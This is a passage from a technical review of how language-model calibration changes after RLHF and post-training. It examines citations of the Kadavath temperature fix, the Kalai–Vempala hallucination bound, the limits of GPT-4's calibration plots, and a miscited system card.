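Kadavath and colleagues reported that their RLHF policies looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. Later papers often cite the poor calibration without mentioning the temperature fix.

The omission matters most in the paper by Xie and colleagues, because they argue that a single temperature often leaves RLHF models overconfident. They cite Anthropic's paper without mentioning its temperature experiment, which is the obvious counterexample. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's temperature suited three multiple-choice tests, whereas Xie and colleagues fitted theirs on general instructions and then applied it to exams. Mentioning both results would have shown that the data used to fit a temperature could matter as much as the number of temperatures.

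Leng and colleagues also don't mention that Anthropic repaired the overconfidence by adjusting the temperature. They list temperature adjustment among the known remedies but cite other work for it, and they cite the Anthropic paper only for finding the problem.

Tian and colleagues write that "combining large pre-trained LMs with temperature scaling" gives very well calibrated predictions, citing Anthropic's paper and two others. But Anthropic's RLHF policies needed the temperature adjustment, to 2.5, while its pre-trained base models were already close to perfect calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions without it.

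He and colleagues include the fix and correctly describe it as a temperature chosen in advance. But they make it sound more general than it was, writing that "previous works" had shown such strategies "could effectively mitigate" the miscalibration of aligned models. They cite only one work, whose evidence was three charts of one company's policies. Kadavath and colleagues had expressed only some hope that calibration could survive some forms of fine-tuning. When He and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-Chat, the results were also more mixed than their summary suggests, because the same temperature made calibration worse in some subjects.

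Citing the paper without mentioning the temperature adjustment can mislead developers into thinking the overconfidence is permanent. If a citation presents the adjustment as a general rule, a developer might set the temperature to 2.5 without checking that value and end up with an underconfident model.

### The hallucination bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must invent facts of a certain kind at a certain rate. They reprint OpenAI's plots to illustrate what happens when post-training reduces that rate.

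Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch at which restaurant. No rule lets a model work out such a fact, so it has to have seen it. They imagine a training set of $n$ documents, each with at most one such fact and none with an error, and a model that writes documents without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

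$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. This simple form assumes that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.

The reasoning starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 40% of the facts in a sample appeared only once, then about 40% of the facts in future text will be ones the sample didn't contain. If a model's output matches real text, about 40% of that output must therefore be statements that weren't in its training data. The model has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 40% is false.

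Suppose there are a million documents, 400,000 of which contain a one-off fact, and a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 39% of its documents, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.1 in at least 29%. Once miscalibration reaches 0.4, the bound is below zero and no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate.

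Kalai and Vempala note that their result gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about things that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or to make mistakes in arithmetic. They also stress that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can move a model away from calibration.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the only answer to some question, $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ the miscalibration at one threshold. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is then at least

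$$s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear only once, the model must have an error rate of at least 18% minus $\delta$.

### What the reprinted plots can support

Kalai and Vempala write in their caption that, as their model suggests, post-training reduces hallucination "at the cost of increasing calibration error". They add that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the generative calibration they study. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. OpenAI compared the probability of an answer with how often such answers were right, while generative calibration compares how often a model produces a statement with how often the statement occurs in real text.

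The theorem also gives no information about a four-option exam. Its bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and an exam question has only three wrong options for each right one. The third term of the bound would be 300 × 1/3, or 100, which makes the lower limit on the hallucination rate about −100, and a rate can't be negative.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option, and it contains no calibration term. With four options, a model's error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve when judging whether answers are valid. Their theory therefore predicts a link between calibration and error for open questions about obscure facts, but the plots they reprint come from multiple-choice tests, where their bound has no such link.

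The plots don't measure hallucination either. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 improved on this, but mostly in comparison with a different model rather than its own base model. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world and 29 points higher at not adding information to a text it had been given.

OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training on TruthfulQA, where RLHF helped a great deal. But TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which appear repeatedly in training data, while the bound from Kalai and colleagues concerns facts that appear only once. They attribute misconceptions to a different cause of error, "garbage in, garbage out". OpenAI therefore published no before-and-after measurement on the kind of fact for which the theorem predicts a trade-off.

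The idea is still partly right, even on exams. A sharpened model samples its most likely answer more often, so it can make fewer errors while its calibration gets worse. But a user can get both fewer errors and good calibration by taking the top answer and correcting its confidence with a temperature. The two goals conflict only when the same probabilities have to be used both to choose the answer and to measure confidence in it.

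The inequality allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't imply that it will. For example, a model that always wrote about the same imaginary lunch would be almost completely miscalibrated and would hallucinate every time. Poor calibration after post-training is therefore not evidence that post-training made a model more truthful.

The plots do support one premise of the theory, that training on log loss can produce a calibrated model, but only for one model on one test. Kalai and colleagues mainly use them this way. The earlier paper's claim that post-training procedures reduce hallucination "at the cost of reducing calibration as well" needs more evidence than the plots contain. A suitable test would measure invented facts and generative calibration in the same model, before and after post-training. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Miao and Kearns that examined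 hallucination, one-off facts and calibration together.

### The system card is the wrong source

One company blog cites the GPT-4 system card for the finding that calibration "rarely survives" post-training. The card contains no such finding. The only mention of calibration in its five main sections is in a list of topics on which OpenAI encourages more research.

The GPT-4 system card could hardly have contained the result, because it compares an early version of GPT-4 with the released one, and both had been through post-training. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it left out the base model because the outside experts testing for dangerous behaviour found it hard to use. A claim that something "rarely" happens would also require tests of many models, and the plots in the main report cover only one.

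The card and the technical report are easy to confuse because OpenAI published the card separately and also included it in the report. The card's figure numbers restart from one, so in the combined document the calibration plots have the same figure number as a chart of TruthfulQA scores. A reference to the plots should therefore name the main report and describe the figure.

### What each source supports

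| Source | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | RLHF policies looked very poorly calibrated on three tests, and a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them | Any claim about stated confidence, or a temperature of 2.5 for other models |
| OpenAI, main report | On part of MMLU, GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and clearly worse afterwards | RLHF as the only cause, a change in stated confidence, a fall in hallucination, or a rule for all models |
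| OpenAI, system card | GPT-4 went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and it tended to hedge | Any calibration result |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 70B's probabilities were generally better calibrated in the base version than in the chat version | An effect of RLHF separate from supervised fine-tuning |
| He and colleagues | Post-trained Llama models were less well calibrated than their base models on average over seven tasks | A single temperature that works for every subject |
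| Xie and colleagues | A single temperature fitted on general text can leave chat models overconfident on exams | A loss of calibration during RLHF, since they tested no base models |
| Leng and colleagues | PPO raised the confidence that models stated, and reward models favoured high confidence ratings | A change in answer probabilities |
| dynomight | GPT-4's stated forecasts were overconfident on 5,000 Manifold questions | Post-training as the cause |
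| Kalai and Vempala | Under idealised conditions, a calibrated model must invent some facts | A measured trade-off between hallucination and calibration in GPT-4 |
| Kalai and colleagues | The bound extends to models that receive questions and can decline to answer | New evidence that base models are calibrated |
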